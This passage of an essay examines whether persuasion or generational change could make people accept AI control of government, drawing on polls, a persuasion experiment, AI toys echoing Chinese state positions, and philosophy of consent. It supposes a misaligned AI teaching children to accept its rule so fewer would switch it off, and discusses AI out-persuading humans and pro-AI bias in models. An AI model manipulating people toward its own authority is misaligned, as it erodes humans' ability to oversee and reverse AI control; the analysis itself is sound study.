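### Persuading adults is quicker

Anyone who wanted people to accept AI control would do better to persuade adults than to wait for children to grow up. If acceptance rose as fast as approval of same-sex marriage did, it would go from 20% to 50% in about 17 years. AI systems might speed up this change, because they already persuade better than most humans.

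*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and elsewhere. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was human. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and a control group chatted about something non-political.

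The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and could win cash prizes. AI still shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than they did. Among people who had initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to humans, depending on the group.

The AI seems to have won by supplying more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

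But most of the effect faded. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of the participants again, typically about ten months after their conversations. The effect of talking to AI had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of talking to humans was no longer detectable. The researchers hadn't registered this follow-up in advance, and the people who returned may differ from those who didn't.

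In the country with 62 cohorts, replacement takes about three years to shift opinion by 1.9 points, the size of the effect in the experiments. The comparison is loose because the experiments measured average agreement on a scale, while the model counts people who accept AI control. It still suggests that even a small persuasive effect could outpace replacement if it lasted. Millions of people talk to chatbots every week, and nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would add to the effect, only maintain it, or start to annoy people.

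The topics also weren't about AI's own power. Voters might be more suspicious of a chatbot arguing that chatbots should run the tax office. Earlier research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues did not find that labelling a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive, but such a label doesn't tell people that the speaker stands to gain.

An AI could argue just as fluently for keeping humans in charge as for giving AI more authority. But whichever side it argues for, opponents can't answer millions of private chatbot conversations that they never see, as they could a speech or a newspaper column.

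### What replacement could still do

Generational replacement is slow, which is a strong objection to the idea that it would cause a handover to AI, but a weaker one to the idea that it would entrench a handover that had already happened.

Suppose a country narrowly votes in 2040 to let AI systems run most of its government. At first, nearly half of its adults have voted against the change, and everyone remembers how things worked before. Opinion could easily swing back, as it has begun to do on same-sex marriage. By 2071, in the country with 62 cohorts, half of all adults would be people who were too young to vote in 2040. If they had come to see the new arrangement as normal, campaigners would have to explain what had been lost before asking them to support a reversal.

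In this case AI would already be in charge, so the population could turn over at its usual rate without having to keep pace with AI. Younger generations might still dislike the system, particularly if it worked badly. But they would need the power to overrule it, and officials might have let that power disappear while most people were content.

Another reply is that some groups turn over much faster than electorates. An electorate takes a lifetime to renew itself, but soldiers, officials and engineers leave their jobs long before they die. If 20% of a group's current members accept AI control and 60% of recruits do, acceptance reaches half once recruits hold three quarters of the posts. With equal intakes, this happens after three quarters of a typical career:

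| Group | Assumed career | Years until half accept AI control |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers at one company | 4 years | 3 |
| Soldiers | 8 years | 6 |
| Officials | 30 years | 22–23 |

These career lengths are illustrative, but if soldiers join at 18, people raised with AI companions could make up half of an army like this one around 2040, about four decades before they make up half of the electorate. That matters because a government that wanted to take back control from an AI system would need people willing to carry out the order, and engineers able to switch the system off or replace it.

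The figures probably overstate how quickly such institutions would change. Generals and senior officials have usually served for decades, so the people giving orders would change much later than those receiving them. Recruits also don't represent their generation. An army can select people who defer to AI, or it can train every officer to question AI. Where voters still control the government, they can require human command whatever the soldiers think. If a state automates its army before these recruits arrive, their opinions won't matter much.

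Longer lives would slow replacement further. If people in the imaginary country lived to 97 instead of 79, there would be 80 adult cohorts, and acceptance would rise by half a point a year. Acceptance would take 60 years to reach half, instead of 46. People who remembered government before AI would also stay in the electorate longer, which would give a country more time to reverse a handover if it still had the means.

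## Whether young people already accept AI authority more than their elders

If growing up with AI makes people accept its authority, young adults should already be a little more accepting of it than their grandparents. The polling evidence is mixed. Young Americans use AI more than older Americans do, but over the past year they have turned against it faster than any other age group. Still, younger adults are usually more willing than older ones to let AI make political decisions, even in countries where a large majority opposes the idea.

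Willingness to let AI make decisions is more relevant to the generational hypothesis than liking or disliking AI. But the age gap in that willingness is weak evidence that growing up with AI causes it, because pollsters in Europe found the same gap in 2021, before any child had used ChatGPT.

### How young Americans cooled on AI

Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026) describes a survey of more than 1,500 people aged 14 to 29, run with the Walton Family Foundation and GSV Ventures. It found that 22% felt excited about AI, down from 36% a year earlier. Hopefulness fell from 27% to 18%, while anger rose from 22% to 31%. Their use of AI barely changed, with about half using it at least once a week and 19% never using it.

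In the same survey, 44% of people who used AI daily were excited about it, compared with 4% of those who never used it. But excitement among daily users had fallen from about 62% a year earlier, a larger drop than in the age group as a whole, so the gap between users and non-users does not by itself show that using AI makes people more enthusiastic about it.

Between 2023 and 2026, young adults also went from being less negative about AI than adults overall to being more negative. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports a yearly survey with Bentley University on whether AI does more harm than good. In 2023, 30% of adults under 30 said it does more harm, compared with 40% of all adults. By 2026 the figures were 47% and 39%.

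Most of this must be intracohort change. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of under-30s who thought AI did more harm than good rose 20 points, from 27% to 47%. In two years, about a sixth of that age group turns 30 and is replaced by new 18-year-olds. Even if every newcomer thought AI did more harm than good and nobody who left had thought so, turnover would add only about 17 points. Many people probably changed their minds. Young people's views changed most, as they did over Watergate, and since they changed this much in two years, they could also change back.

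Other polls from 2026 also mostly show that young adults like AI no more than older adults do. Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026) covers a February survey of 5,119 American adults. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* breaks down a Quinnipiac University phone poll of 1,397 adults by generation. Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) reports results from a later Pew survey, and Net.hr's *Životna dob i debljina novčanika odredit će volite li umjetnu inteligenciju* describes a Public First poll that Politico published.

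| Source | Opinion | Youngest adults | Older comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | AI will be bad for society | 48% (18–29) | 35% (65 and over) |
| The Decoder | Concerned about AI | 78% (Gen Z) | 82% (Baby Boomers) |
| The Decoder | AI will mean fewer jobs | 81% (Gen Z) | 66% (Baby Boomers) |
| Axios | More concerned than excited | 55% (under 30) | 51% (30–49) |
| Net.hr | AI will improve both their own prospects and society | 19% (18–24) | 28% (35–44) |

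The first row makes older people look friendlier to AI than they are. In Pew's February survey, nearly equal shares of adults under 30 (14%) and adults 65 and over (15%) expected AI to be good for society. The older group was 13 points less likely to expect harm, but also 13 points more likely to be unsure (21% versus 8%), perhaps because only 23% of older adults use chatbots, compared with 66% of adults under 30. Nobody knows what the undecided will think of AI once they have more experience of it.

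Worries about jobs explain some of young people's pessimism. Carrier Management (2026) reports that almost three quarters of American adults under 30 think AI will reduce the number of jobs, up from 61% two years earlier. In the Public First poll, 43% of people who felt very secure financially expected AI to improve their own lives and society, compared with 18% of those who couldn't afford basic necessities. The pollsters caution that this doesn't prove money worries cause pessimism. Still, a 22-year-old who can't find her first job has a reason to resent AI that she may no longer have at 40. If so, part of young people's hostility is an age effect and will fade as they settle into work.

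The pattern may also be limited to the United States. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) summarises surveys in 25 countries, where older adults were particularly likely to be more concerned than excited. According to Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), the interviews outside the United States took place between January and April 2025, before the steepest fall in enthusiasm among young Americans. Young people elsewhere may or may not have become less enthusiastic since then.

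These questions all measure how people feel about AI or what they expect it to do, which can differ from whether they would accept its authority. For example, a person can expect AI to destroy jobs and still want it to replace their representative in Congress.

### The poll in which 41% would let AI make policy

Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* (2025) surveyed 1,496 likely American voters aged 18 to 39 around the start of November 2025. It found that 41% favoured taking power away from most human lawmakers and giving an advanced AI system authority over most public policy, while 49% were opposed. Far more opponents than supporters felt strongly. Most surveys of young people don't ask about practical authority, as this one did.

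The wording made it easier to say yes. Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025) gives the questions in full. Just before asking about policy, the pollsters told respondents that "Many Americans are unhappy" with the effectiveness of officials, agencies and politicians. They also asked them to suppose that AI continues to improve. They didn't mention errors, hacking or who would own the system. They introduced a question about letting AI determine people's rights by mentioning dissatisfaction with the Constitution and the Supreme Court, and 36% were in favour. When they asked about putting AI in charge of the world's largest militaries, they said the aim was to reduce deaths from war, and 35% agreed.

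Rasmussen's article described the 36% as people who would let AI "replace" the Constitution and the Supreme Court. The question was about revising the Constitution, which would still be drastic.

The pollsters also did not ask whether voters could take the power back. Some supporters may have pictured an experiment that Congress could end the following year. So even if the 41% figure were fair, it would not measure support for irreversible AI control.

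The Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, sponsored the poll, and the topline results list StoppingSocialism.com as Rasmussen's partner. Heartland's Donald Kendal said the results showed an "AI strong man mentality" among the young. Heartland campaigns against concentrated government power, so an alarming result helps its cause, though that alone doesn't make the result wrong.

The sample gives better reason for doubt. According to Rasmussen Reports' published breakdowns, about 48% of respondents under 30 approved of Donald Trump's performance as president. Harvard Institute of Politics' *Harvard Youth Poll* (2025), which surveyed 2,040 Americans aged 18 to 29 that same week, found 29%. That gap is wide, even allowing for differences between likely voters and young people in general. It matters because 57% of Trump's strong approvers favoured AI policymaking, compared with 24% of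 his strong disapprovers. A sample with fewer approvers would probably have shown less support for AI.

Some respondents may also have just picked the first answer listed. Among the 86 who hadn't finished high school, 44% strongly approved of Trump, half strongly supported AI control of policy, and 40% strongly supported each of the other two proposals. Each of those answers was listed first. With so few people, this could be chance or sincere opinion, but careless answering would produce similar results.

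The biggest gap is that Rasmussen questioned nobody over 39. The results are often taken as news about a generation, yet a 60-year-old who read the same preamble about useless politicians might have agreed just as readily. Within the sample there was a steep difference by age:

| Age | In favour of AI control of most policy | Opposed |
|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 48% | 43% |
| 25–29 | 53% | 37% |
| 30–34 | 36% | 55% |
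| 35–39 | 27% | 59% |

Childhood use of chatbots can't have caused this difference. The group most willing to be governed by AI, those aged 25 to 29, were all adults when ChatGPT came out, and the youngest people in the survey were about 15.

### What people of all ages say about AI in government

Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025), in *Democracy by algorithm?*, provide a much better comparison. In November 2024 they surveyed adults of all ages in Britain and Japan, with 990 and 2,117 usable responses respectively. They asked how much people would support AI helping members of parliament to make better decisions, and "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians", each on a scale from 1 (no support at all) to 5 (complete support).

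People were much less willing to let AI replace politicians' decisions than to let it help with them. Average support for replacement was 1.40 in Britain, where nearly four in five people chose the lowest answer, and 2.21 in Japan. In both countries, support fell by about 0.01 with each year of age, so a 20-year-old would score about half a point higher than a 70-year-old with the same education, politics and other characteristics. A typical British 20-year-old would therefore score roughly 1.7, still much closer to total rejection than to support.

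The age gap remained after Pickering and colleagues accounted for whether people feared AI, thought it beneficial or knew how it could help them. So familiarity with AI doesn't fully explain why young people are more willing to let it make decisions. In Britain, age made no clear difference to support for AI as an assistant, which suggests that older Britons object mainly to handing over the decision. The gap could reflect how old people are or when they were born, and a single survey can't separate the two.

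An earlier survey found far more support, probably because of its wording. In 2021, IE University in Spain reported that 51% of Europeans would replace some members of parliament with algorithms. The Next Web's *Majority of Europeans would replace government with AI* reports a sample of 2,769 people and over 60% support among those aged 25 to 34. Most people over 55 disagreed, according to Proto Thema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms survey shows* (2021). The survey proposed cutting the number of parliamentarians and giving their seats to an algorithm, so some supporters may mainly have wanted fewer politicians.

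Countries differed as much as generations did. Mobiinside reports about 75% support in China and 66% in Spain, while 60% of Americans and 69% of Britons were opposed. These figures are rough because the sample was 2,769 people across 11 countries, or about 250 per country, but they suggest that country can matter more than generation.

The age gap doesn't appear in every survey. In IE University's 2019 survey, a quarter of Europeans preferred AI to politicians for important decisions, and TechCentral describes the results as consistent across age groups. It is hard to say whether young people had become keener on the idea by 2021 or the new wording appealed to them more.

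People also accept AI more readily for some tasks than for others. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 5,023 American adults, found that 70% would give AI at least a small role in looking for fraud in claims for government benefits, and 61% in identifying criminal suspects, but 73% wanted it to have no role in advising people about their faith in God. No more than about a third wanted it to have a big role in any of the tasks listed. In Harvard's poll, 52% of young adults trusted AI with school or work tasks, but 23% trusted its advice on their personal lives and 18% trusted it to support their mental health.

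People treat other experts in roughly the same way. They might trust an accountant with their taxes but not with advice about marriage. This selectiveness counts against the idea that trust in a homework chatbot spreads by itself to everything else. But a government could still hand AI one reasonable-looking task after another, starting with benefit fraud, without ever asking voters about the overall transfer of authority.

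Voters have had at least one chance to act on such opinions. Tama, a city of 150,000 people on the edge of Tokyo, has had an "AI mayor" on the ballot more than once. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) reports that support fell at later elections, and that in 2022 the AI mayor received only 516 votes. One candidacy in one suburb proves little, but it is a reminder that people can easily tell a pollster they would try something without voting for it. The same paper cites a 2024 study in which more than 60% of people approved of a system that gave AI a quarter of the weight in decisions and politicians the rest, so that people could still overrule the AI.

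### Trust in AI or distrust of politicians

People may support AI rule because they think highly of AI or because they think little of politicians. Kendal gave the second explanation for Heartland's results, and The Washington Times (2025) quotes him as saying that young voters believe the system is failing them "economically and politically". The director of IE University's 2019 survey likewise thought his results probably reflected growing mistrust of governments.

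Young Americans have little faith in their politicians. In Harvard's poll, only 13% thought the country was heading in the right direction, and 64% described its democracy as in trouble or already failed. Congressional Democrats and Republicans both had approval ratings below 30%. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas use the term "deferred trust" to mean that people who have lost confidence in humans transfer it to a machine they consider neutral. In their small study of Colombian students, those who trusted people less chose AI more often. The students who trusted AI most also used technology less than the others, which is the reverse of what the generational hypothesis predicts.

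The larger surveys don't support the idea that distrust of government makes people want AI instead. In Japan, Pickering and colleagues found that people who trusted the government more were also more willing to let AI decide. In Britain they found no clear relationship. They also cite German research in which people with populist views, who tend to distrust elites, were sceptical of AI in politics. In Heartland's own poll, supporters of the sitting president, Donald Trump, were the ones who favoured AI rule, though people can approve of a president and still distrust the civil service.

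This may be because people don't see AI as an alternative to the powerful, since a government would buy the system and a large company would build it. Young Americans trust those companies very little. Financial Express' *70% young Americans distrust AI’s biggest names as fears over jobs* describes a CNBC and Generation Lab survey of 1,088 people aged 18 to 34. When it came to acting responsibly on AI, about 70% distrusted Sam Altman of OpenAI and 76% distrusted Dario Amodei of Anthropic. When asked who should make the rules for AI, 40% chose the federal government, 36% an independent expert body, and only 8% wanted no regulation. Many young people who think badly of Washington would therefore still rather have it regulate AI companies than leave them alone.

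If distrust of politicians does explain some of the support, growing up with chatbots explains less of it, and an honest government might win those people back. But a protest vote is usually safe because voters can reverse it at the next election. If the vote gave AI systems power that nobody could take back, they would keep it even after the voters' anger had passed.

### Three ways to read the evidence

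The generational hypothesis may be failing. Young adults have had more contact with chatbots than any other age group except people in their thirties and forties, yet they have still become more negative about AI. In Gallup's survey of Gen Z, 59% of school pupils had talked to their parents about AI, and 79% of those had discussed the risk of relying on it too much. That is nearly half of all pupils, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes that older people will pass on their objections.

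This reading is convincing about enthusiasm but much less so about authority, since young people still seem more willing than older people to accept it in most of the surveys that compare them. Enthusiasm and acceptance can differ because people can accept a decision without liking whoever makes it.

These cohorts may also have met AI too late to test the hypothesis. The youngest people in Gallup's survey were about 10 or 11 when ChatGPT came out, and the oldest were in their mid-twenties. They remember school without chatbots, and many remember teachers complaining when chatbots arrived. A child who has a talking AI toy at three and an AI tutor at six won't remember school before AI or teachers' complaints about its arrival.

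Gallup's results contain a few hints that younger members of Gen Z differ from older ones. School pupils were more likely than Gen Z adults to use AI every week (56% against 48%). Younger members were also much less likely to think that AI designed to finish tasks faster would very likely make learning harder. But a 15-year-old isn't competing for an entry-level job and may not yet have noticed the gaps in his learning. By the time he is 25, he could easily become as worried as the older members are now.

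Defenders of the hypothesis can't go on saying forever that the real AI generation hasn't grown up yet, because that would explain away any disappointing poll. The reply will no longer work if the children who were six when ChatGPT came out are no more accepting of AI authority by their late twenties than earlier cohorts were.

The third reading is that people can resent a technology and still depend on it. Anger about AI rose by nine points in a year while use stayed the same. Eight in ten of Gallup's respondents thought tools designed for speed would probably make learning harder, yet half of them used AI every week. More than half the pupils expected to need AI skills in further education, a larger share than the year before. In Pew's February survey, a fifth of adults under 30 had turned to chatbots for emotional support or advice, compared with 2% of those aged 65 and over, although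 the younger group was more pessimistic.

*Youth poll* (Talev, 2026) describes both fatalism and mistrust in young Americans' views of AI. Fatalism could matter more than affection. A nurse might hate the software that sets her shifts, for example, but not campaign to remove it because she assumes every hospital will have something similar.

Of the three readings, resentful dependence fits the American figures best, since it explains why people keep using something they increasingly dislike. But it gives the generational hypothesis very little support. People who resent AI want to be able to stop using it, and 61% of American adults told Kennedy and colleagues that they would like more control over how AI is used in their lives. If they still lost the power to overrule AI, it would be because nobody could run hospitals or tax offices without it, which could happen to a population of any age.

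### A survey that could decide between them

Pollsters could put Heartland's question to adults of every age and have useful results within weeks. Showing the remark about unhappy Americans to a random half of them would reveal how much of the support comes from that preamble. Pollsters could also offer some people a third option, such as a panel of experts or citizens chosen by lot. If support for AI fell sharply when people had another alternative to politicians, distrust of politicians would be the likelier cause of that support.

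Testing the generational hypothesis takes longer. Researchers would need to ask new samples of people aged about 12 and over the same questions every year or two, and also follow a panel of young people into their thirties. The survey would record when each person first used a chatbot and how much they have used one. Its main question should be whether someone who loses a school place or a benefit through an automated decision should always be able to have a person overrule it, rather than whether respondents trust AI.

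The key comparison is between 20-year-olds in 2036, who were six when ChatGPT came out, and 20-year-olds in 2026, who were about 16. Researchers would have to allow for any change among older adults over the same decade.

| Reading | Would 20-year-olds in 2036 be readier to give up human appeal? | What else would researchers see? |
|---|---|---|
| The hypothesis is failing | No | Heavy childhood users are no more willing than light users |
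| Today's young adults met AI too late | Yes, by more than older adults over the same years | The difference is largest among heavy childhood users and remains at 35 |
| People resent AI but depend on it | No | People do worse without AI than earlier cohorts did, and still use it while disliking it |

People risk nothing by answering questions about rights, so the survey should include a choice with something at stake. Researchers could let participants decide whether software or a person awards them a small bonus, give some of them an unfair result, and count how many pay a little of their own money to appeal. They could test dependence on AI by timing people on an ordinary task, such as filling in a tax form, with it and then without it.

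The work would have to start soon, because pollsters can't go back to ask what 20-year-olds thought in 2026.

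## Who controls what children's AI teaches, and whether later acceptance is consent

If a survey in 2036 found that people who grew up with chatbots were more willing to give up the right to appeal to a human, it wouldn't show who had taught them this or whether their willingness made AI control legitimate. Companies and governments have the most influence over what children's AI teaches, but the evidence is at least as consistent with children getting used to AI because it is convenient as with anyone deliberately teaching them to accept it. Either way, their approval would be a weak justification for AI control, especially if they could not withdraw it.

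### What companies can teach, and what they gain

A company that trains a language model strongly influences what the model tells children and can decide which toy makers may use it. OpenAI used this power when it cut off FoloToy over its talking bear. *AI-powered children's toys are here, but are they safe?* (Bacon, 2025) reports that FoloToy, after conducting its own safety review, announced the bear's return before the end of November 2025. OpenAI also has a partnership with Mattel, which makes Barbie, so a decision at one supplier could change what many toys tell children.

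The most obvious motive for companies is money. Common Sense Media (2026) found that some toys come with only 30 hours of free use a month, so a child's fondness for the toy gives her parents a reason to keep paying. A company can profit from this whether or not the child grows up to want AI in government. Her political views matter more to the company if she might vote for laws that restrict its products. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that gain from replacing people with AI to use their growing wealth to influence public opinion and policy.

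Some evidence suggests that current models promote AI. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models for ranked advice on what to study, which career to choose, where to invest and what business to start. About 75% of the lists of five suggestions included AI, usually in first place. Nearly every list of things to study included it. The models also estimated salaries. When the researchers changed only the job title, from an ordinary one to an AI-related one, the estimates rose by about 10%, although the AI jobs in these pairs paid only about 3% more.

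A 16-year-old who asks a chatbot what to study will therefore probably read that AI is the best choice. But the finding concerns careers and money, and nothing in it suggests that a company wanted the bias. It also doesn't show that models favour a machine's judgement over a person's. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) examined this by comparing the trust models express with the trust their choices reveal, and the biases were inconsistent.

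### Toys that repeat government positions

Governments can shape what children's AI teaches through school curricula and through rules on which models companies may offer. The clearest evidence of this comes from two Chinese toys.

The China Media Project, a research group, obtained a manufacturer's test records for Talking Tom, an AI toy cat. The testers had asked it hundreds of questions, most of them harmless, such as how to spell "elephant". When one tester called Xi Jinping autocratic, the toy replied that this was completely wrong and that the people deeply loved him, then suggested talking about something happier. The toy did not respond to a prompt about Tiananmen. When a tester said "Taiwanese separatists", the model generated an answer that the toy never spoke.

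The company that supplied the model had apparently filed it with China's internet regulator, whose safety standards prioritize protecting "core socialist values". The toy's manufacturer still checked the finished product for political mistakes. The questions the toy ignores may matter more than the slogans it uses. A girl who repeats a slogan at dinner may learn that her grandfather disagrees, but if the toy ignores her question, she may just think it didn't hear.

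Similar answers have reached buyers abroad. NBC News tested Miiloo, a Chinese plush toy among the top inexpensive results for AI toys on Amazon, according to Santa Clara University's *Bunnies that switch voices, sunflowers that claim to be cacti*. When testers asked whether Taiwan was a country, the toy lowered its voice and called it "an inalienable part of China", The Week's *Why AI-powered toys are ringing alarm bells* reports. Futurism's *Bow to Your Leader* adds that the toy scolded testers for comparing Xi Jinping to Winnie the Pooh.

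These tests show that a toy can repeat a government's position, but because the testers were adults, they don't show that hearing it changes a child's mind. New textbooks did, however, increase Chinese students' trust in officials. The toys' answers also promoted the Chinese state, not rule by machines, and a government that wants loyalty to itself has good reason to use AI only as a mouthpiece.

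Beijing also has an economic motive. In Xinhua's *AI breathes more emotional value into time-honored toy industry* (2026), an industry ministry official calls AI toys a new engine for the toy business, and a research institute expects the Chinese market to reach 85 billion yuan, about $12.5 billion, by 2030. Xinhua's *AI-powered toys entering Chinese children's playrooms* describes BubblePal, a device that clips onto a child's toys. It uses Chinese models in China and can work with ChatGPT abroad, so children in different countries could hear different answers about Taiwan from the same device.

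Taking this power away from companies usually means giving more of it to governments. In December 2026, American consumer advocates urged states to ban AI toys and argued that nobody can rely on corporations to judge whether the toys are safe, according to Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand* (2026). Jenny Gibson, who co-wrote a Cambridge University study of AI toys, prefers regulation to a ban. She also wants AI companies to cut off toy makers that lack proper safeguards, which would give those AI companies more power. A rule against toys discussing sex with four-year-olds is easy to defend, but a regulator that can enforce it could also enforce a rule about politics.

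### Parents, and Shlegeris's argument about isolation

Parents decide whether to buy a toy, but they often have little control over it afterwards. The consumer group PIRG found that some AI toys have few parental controls, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025). Santa Clara University's article mentions a toy that said it wouldn't "tell anyone else" what it heard, though the company's data policy suggested otherwise. Children who believe this may tell the toy things they hide from their parents, who will then know less about what the toy is teaching.

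The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argues that parents could eventually have far more control than they do now. He imagines a future in which AI systems do roughly what people ask, no person or small group has seized power, and everyone has enough to live on. Even then, he thinks AI would speed up cultural change and manipulate people more skilfully, giving parents good reason to fear the outside world.

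AI would also make it easier to keep children away from that world. Today, a religious family that wants this must vet books, find a suitable curriculum and live near people who share its beliefs, and its children may later struggle to find work. An AI system could write thousands of enjoyable novels that fit the family's beliefs, teach advanced calculus without mentioning evolution, and read every message the children receive. If nobody needed a job, the children would lose less by growing up in isolation.

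Very long lives would then stop younger members of a congregation from replacing older ones, so replacement would not contribute to changes of opinion there. The elders who set the rules in 2025 could still be enforcing them in 3025, much as in Mannheim's imaginary society where one generation lives for ever.

Some of Shlegeris's friends object that people who reflected carefully would want their beliefs to follow the evidence. He replies that most people care more about a belief central to their identity than about a principle for revising beliefs, and would switch AIs if theirs told them their faith was unfounded. He isn't confident that the future will look like this, and nobody can test the prediction yet, but it fits the evidence that parents with firm, consistent views pass them on more successfully.

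His argument weakens the generational hypothesis, because parents who oppose AI control could use these tools to raise children who oppose it too. But those parents would rely on an AI system to choose what their children read and hear. If the system later changed the lessons slightly, the family might have no independent way to notice.

### An AI with a plan, or no plan at all

A misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with those of the people who made it, could in principle teach children to accept its rule so that fewer people would be willing to switch it off. Like the companies, it could influence children through daily conversation. There is no known evidence that an AI system has tried this.

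It would also be a strange strategy. Children take many years to become voters, and companies replace their models about once a year, so the AI would have to work on behalf of successors that might not share its goals. An AI able to plan that far ahead could probably find a quicker method, such as persuading adults.

Behaviour can, however, pass from one model to another unintentionally. In conversations in early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot took on a volatile and sometimes hostile character that called itself Sydney. Users posted these conversations and journalists wrote about them, and companies then trained later models on this text. Kulveit and colleagues report that other companies' models behave like Sydney after a few lines of prompting. A habit of praising AI could spread in the same way, and outsiders would have trouble telling whether any person or system had intended it.

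Acceptance could also grow out of convenience. According to Xinhua's article on playrooms, one buyer of an AI toy wrote online that they didn't always have time for their child and wanted something that "listens and responds". A parent who wants help, a company that wants a sale and a child who wants to talk could bring about this acceptance without having any opinion on who should run the country.

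Some of the lessons are accidental. In the Cambridge study, a five-year-old said "I love you" to Gabbo, a toy with an OpenAI chatbot inside, and it answered with a reminder to "ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided". Gabbo's maker surely didn't plan whatever the child learned from that reply.

Convenience is the best supported of these explanations because it requires only motives that people already have. But none of the evidence comes from tracking children who used AI toys to see whether they are later willing to accept AI control.

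### The consent argument, premise by premise

If people who grew up with AI later vote to let it govern, it seems undemocratic to overrule them. The argument that their approval might not settle the matter goes as follows:

1. If AI systems raise people to approve of AI control, those people will approve of it.
2. In that case, the controller will have produced their approval.
3. A controller's power isn't justified by approval that the controller itself produced.
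4. Therefore, their approval doesn't justify AI control.

The first premise assumes that such an upbringing works, which the history of political education gives reason to doubt. The second can be false even if people do approve, because they may have compared AI with politicians and preferred AI for good reasons. It also requires that a controller produced their approval, and if people approve because AI is convenient, it isn't clear that a controller did so. The conclusion is also limited, because even if people's approval counted for nothing, AI control might have some other justification, such as preventing a war.

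The third premise matters most morally. The philosopher Bernard Williams defended a version of it for states, which *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints* (Aytac, 2022) examines in detail. Williams held that a state must offer everyone it rules an acceptable justification of its power, because otherwise it is merely forcing them to obey. Under his critical theory principle, their acceptance doesn't count if the state's coercive power produced it, so a government that indoctrinates its citizens can't cite their support to justify its power.

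Williams also argued that if someone learns that the sole reason she accepts a moral claim is that somebody's power made her accept it, she no longer has a reason to believe it. This test is less severe than it first appears, because it applies only when she has no other reason. For example, a woman whose childhood tutor praised AI government might later spend ten years dealing with an honest, efficient AI tax office. Her upbringing made her favourable to AI, but she now has another reason for her view.

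Aytac accepts that such circular support is bad reasoning, but denies that it always shows domination. For example, someone might accept their state's claims because their sense of identity depends on the state's power over other people. The state's power produced their acceptance, but the state didn't coerce them. Aytac would therefore revise the principle to rule out only acceptance that comes from domination.

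This distinction matters for AI because children don't use talking toys under threat. A compulsory AI tutor comes closer to Williams's case, since a state can punish parents who keep their children out of school. Acceptance that grows out of convenience may be a poor guide to whether AI control is good, even if it isn't the result of oppression.

### Elster's fox and the missing option

Jon Elster's account of adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983) deals better with the case where nobody planned anything. An adaptive preference forms when people stop wanting something because they can't have it, usually without noticing the reason. The book's title comes from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Nobody has to manipulate the fox, although the owner of the vineyard benefits from his change of mind.

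The parents in the town without an appeals office may be in the same position. They say they don't want to appeal the software's decisions, but they have never been able to. One way to find out is to reopen the office. If many of them start using it, their earlier contentment was probably adaptive. If they try it for a few years and still prefer the software, their preference deserves more respect because they have learned from comparing the two.

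But AI control removes the option this test depends on. Once nobody can run the office, there is no longer a way to tell whether the town's residents are content or resigned.

Adaptation isn't always a mistake, though. A man who can't become a professional footballer is better off if he stops wanting to, and people who never expected to overrule an AI system might lead perfectly happy lives. Elster's argument gives a reason to distrust their approval as a judgement between alternatives, but it doesn't show that they are unhappy or would choose differently if they could.

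### Lewis's poultry-keeper, and Carlsmith's reply

In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), C. S. Lewis imagined a generation gaining the power to choose its descendants' values. He called the small group who would use this power the conditioners. Later generations might have marvellous machines, but the conditioners would already have decided how those generations would use them.

Lewis didn't object to traditional moral teachers, who passed on standards that they believed and tried to follow themselves. He compared them to "old birds teaching young birds to fly", and the conditioners to a poultry-keeper, who raises birds for purposes the birds know nothing about. A Roman father who tells his son that it is noble to die for one's country is teaching him if he believes it, and conditioning him if he doesn't but finds brave sons useful.

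If a toy promises a child secrecy while its maker collects the conversation, the maker is treating the child as Lewis's poultry-keeper treats young birds, using the child for purposes the child doesn't know about. Lewis's distinction applies whether or not the child enjoys the toy.

In a 2024 essay about the book, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith agrees that people could shape future values tyrannically but thinks Lewis's idea of tyranny is too broad. Lewis held that only an objective moral law, which binds teachers and pupils alike, can stop moral influence from being tyranny. On this view, if there is no such law, ordinary parents are tyrants too, and so are artists, friends and anyone else who changes what other people care about.

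Carlsmith also argues that being made by someone doesn't make a person less free. Suppose he can create either Alice, who wants only paperclips, or Bob, who loves joy, and he chooses Bob because he can predict what Bob will do. Bob still thinks and chooses for himself, without coercion. That is very different from breaking into an existing Alice's house and altering her brain until she thinks like Bob.

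A child with an AI companion fits neither case. Unlike Bob, she already exists when the teaching starts, but at three she has no settled view of government to override. Carlsmith similarly points out that parents can't simply respect a young child's values, because some of them don't exist yet and somebody has to help form them.

He proposes asking whether people agree to the influence, understand what they are getting into and are free to leave, and whether it reaches them through argument or by direct interference with their brains. A small child can hardly meet the first three conditions with any teacher. But a teenager can meet them much better with a debating club than with a chatbot that hides its purpose and makes her feel guilty for saying goodbye.

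Carlsmith also doesn't think that people's contentment proves an arrangement is legitimate. He gives the example of a dictator who fills the future with happy copies of himself, all loyal to his regime. No one's brain has been altered against their will, but this still looks like tyranny over the future.

### What makes an AI upbringing different

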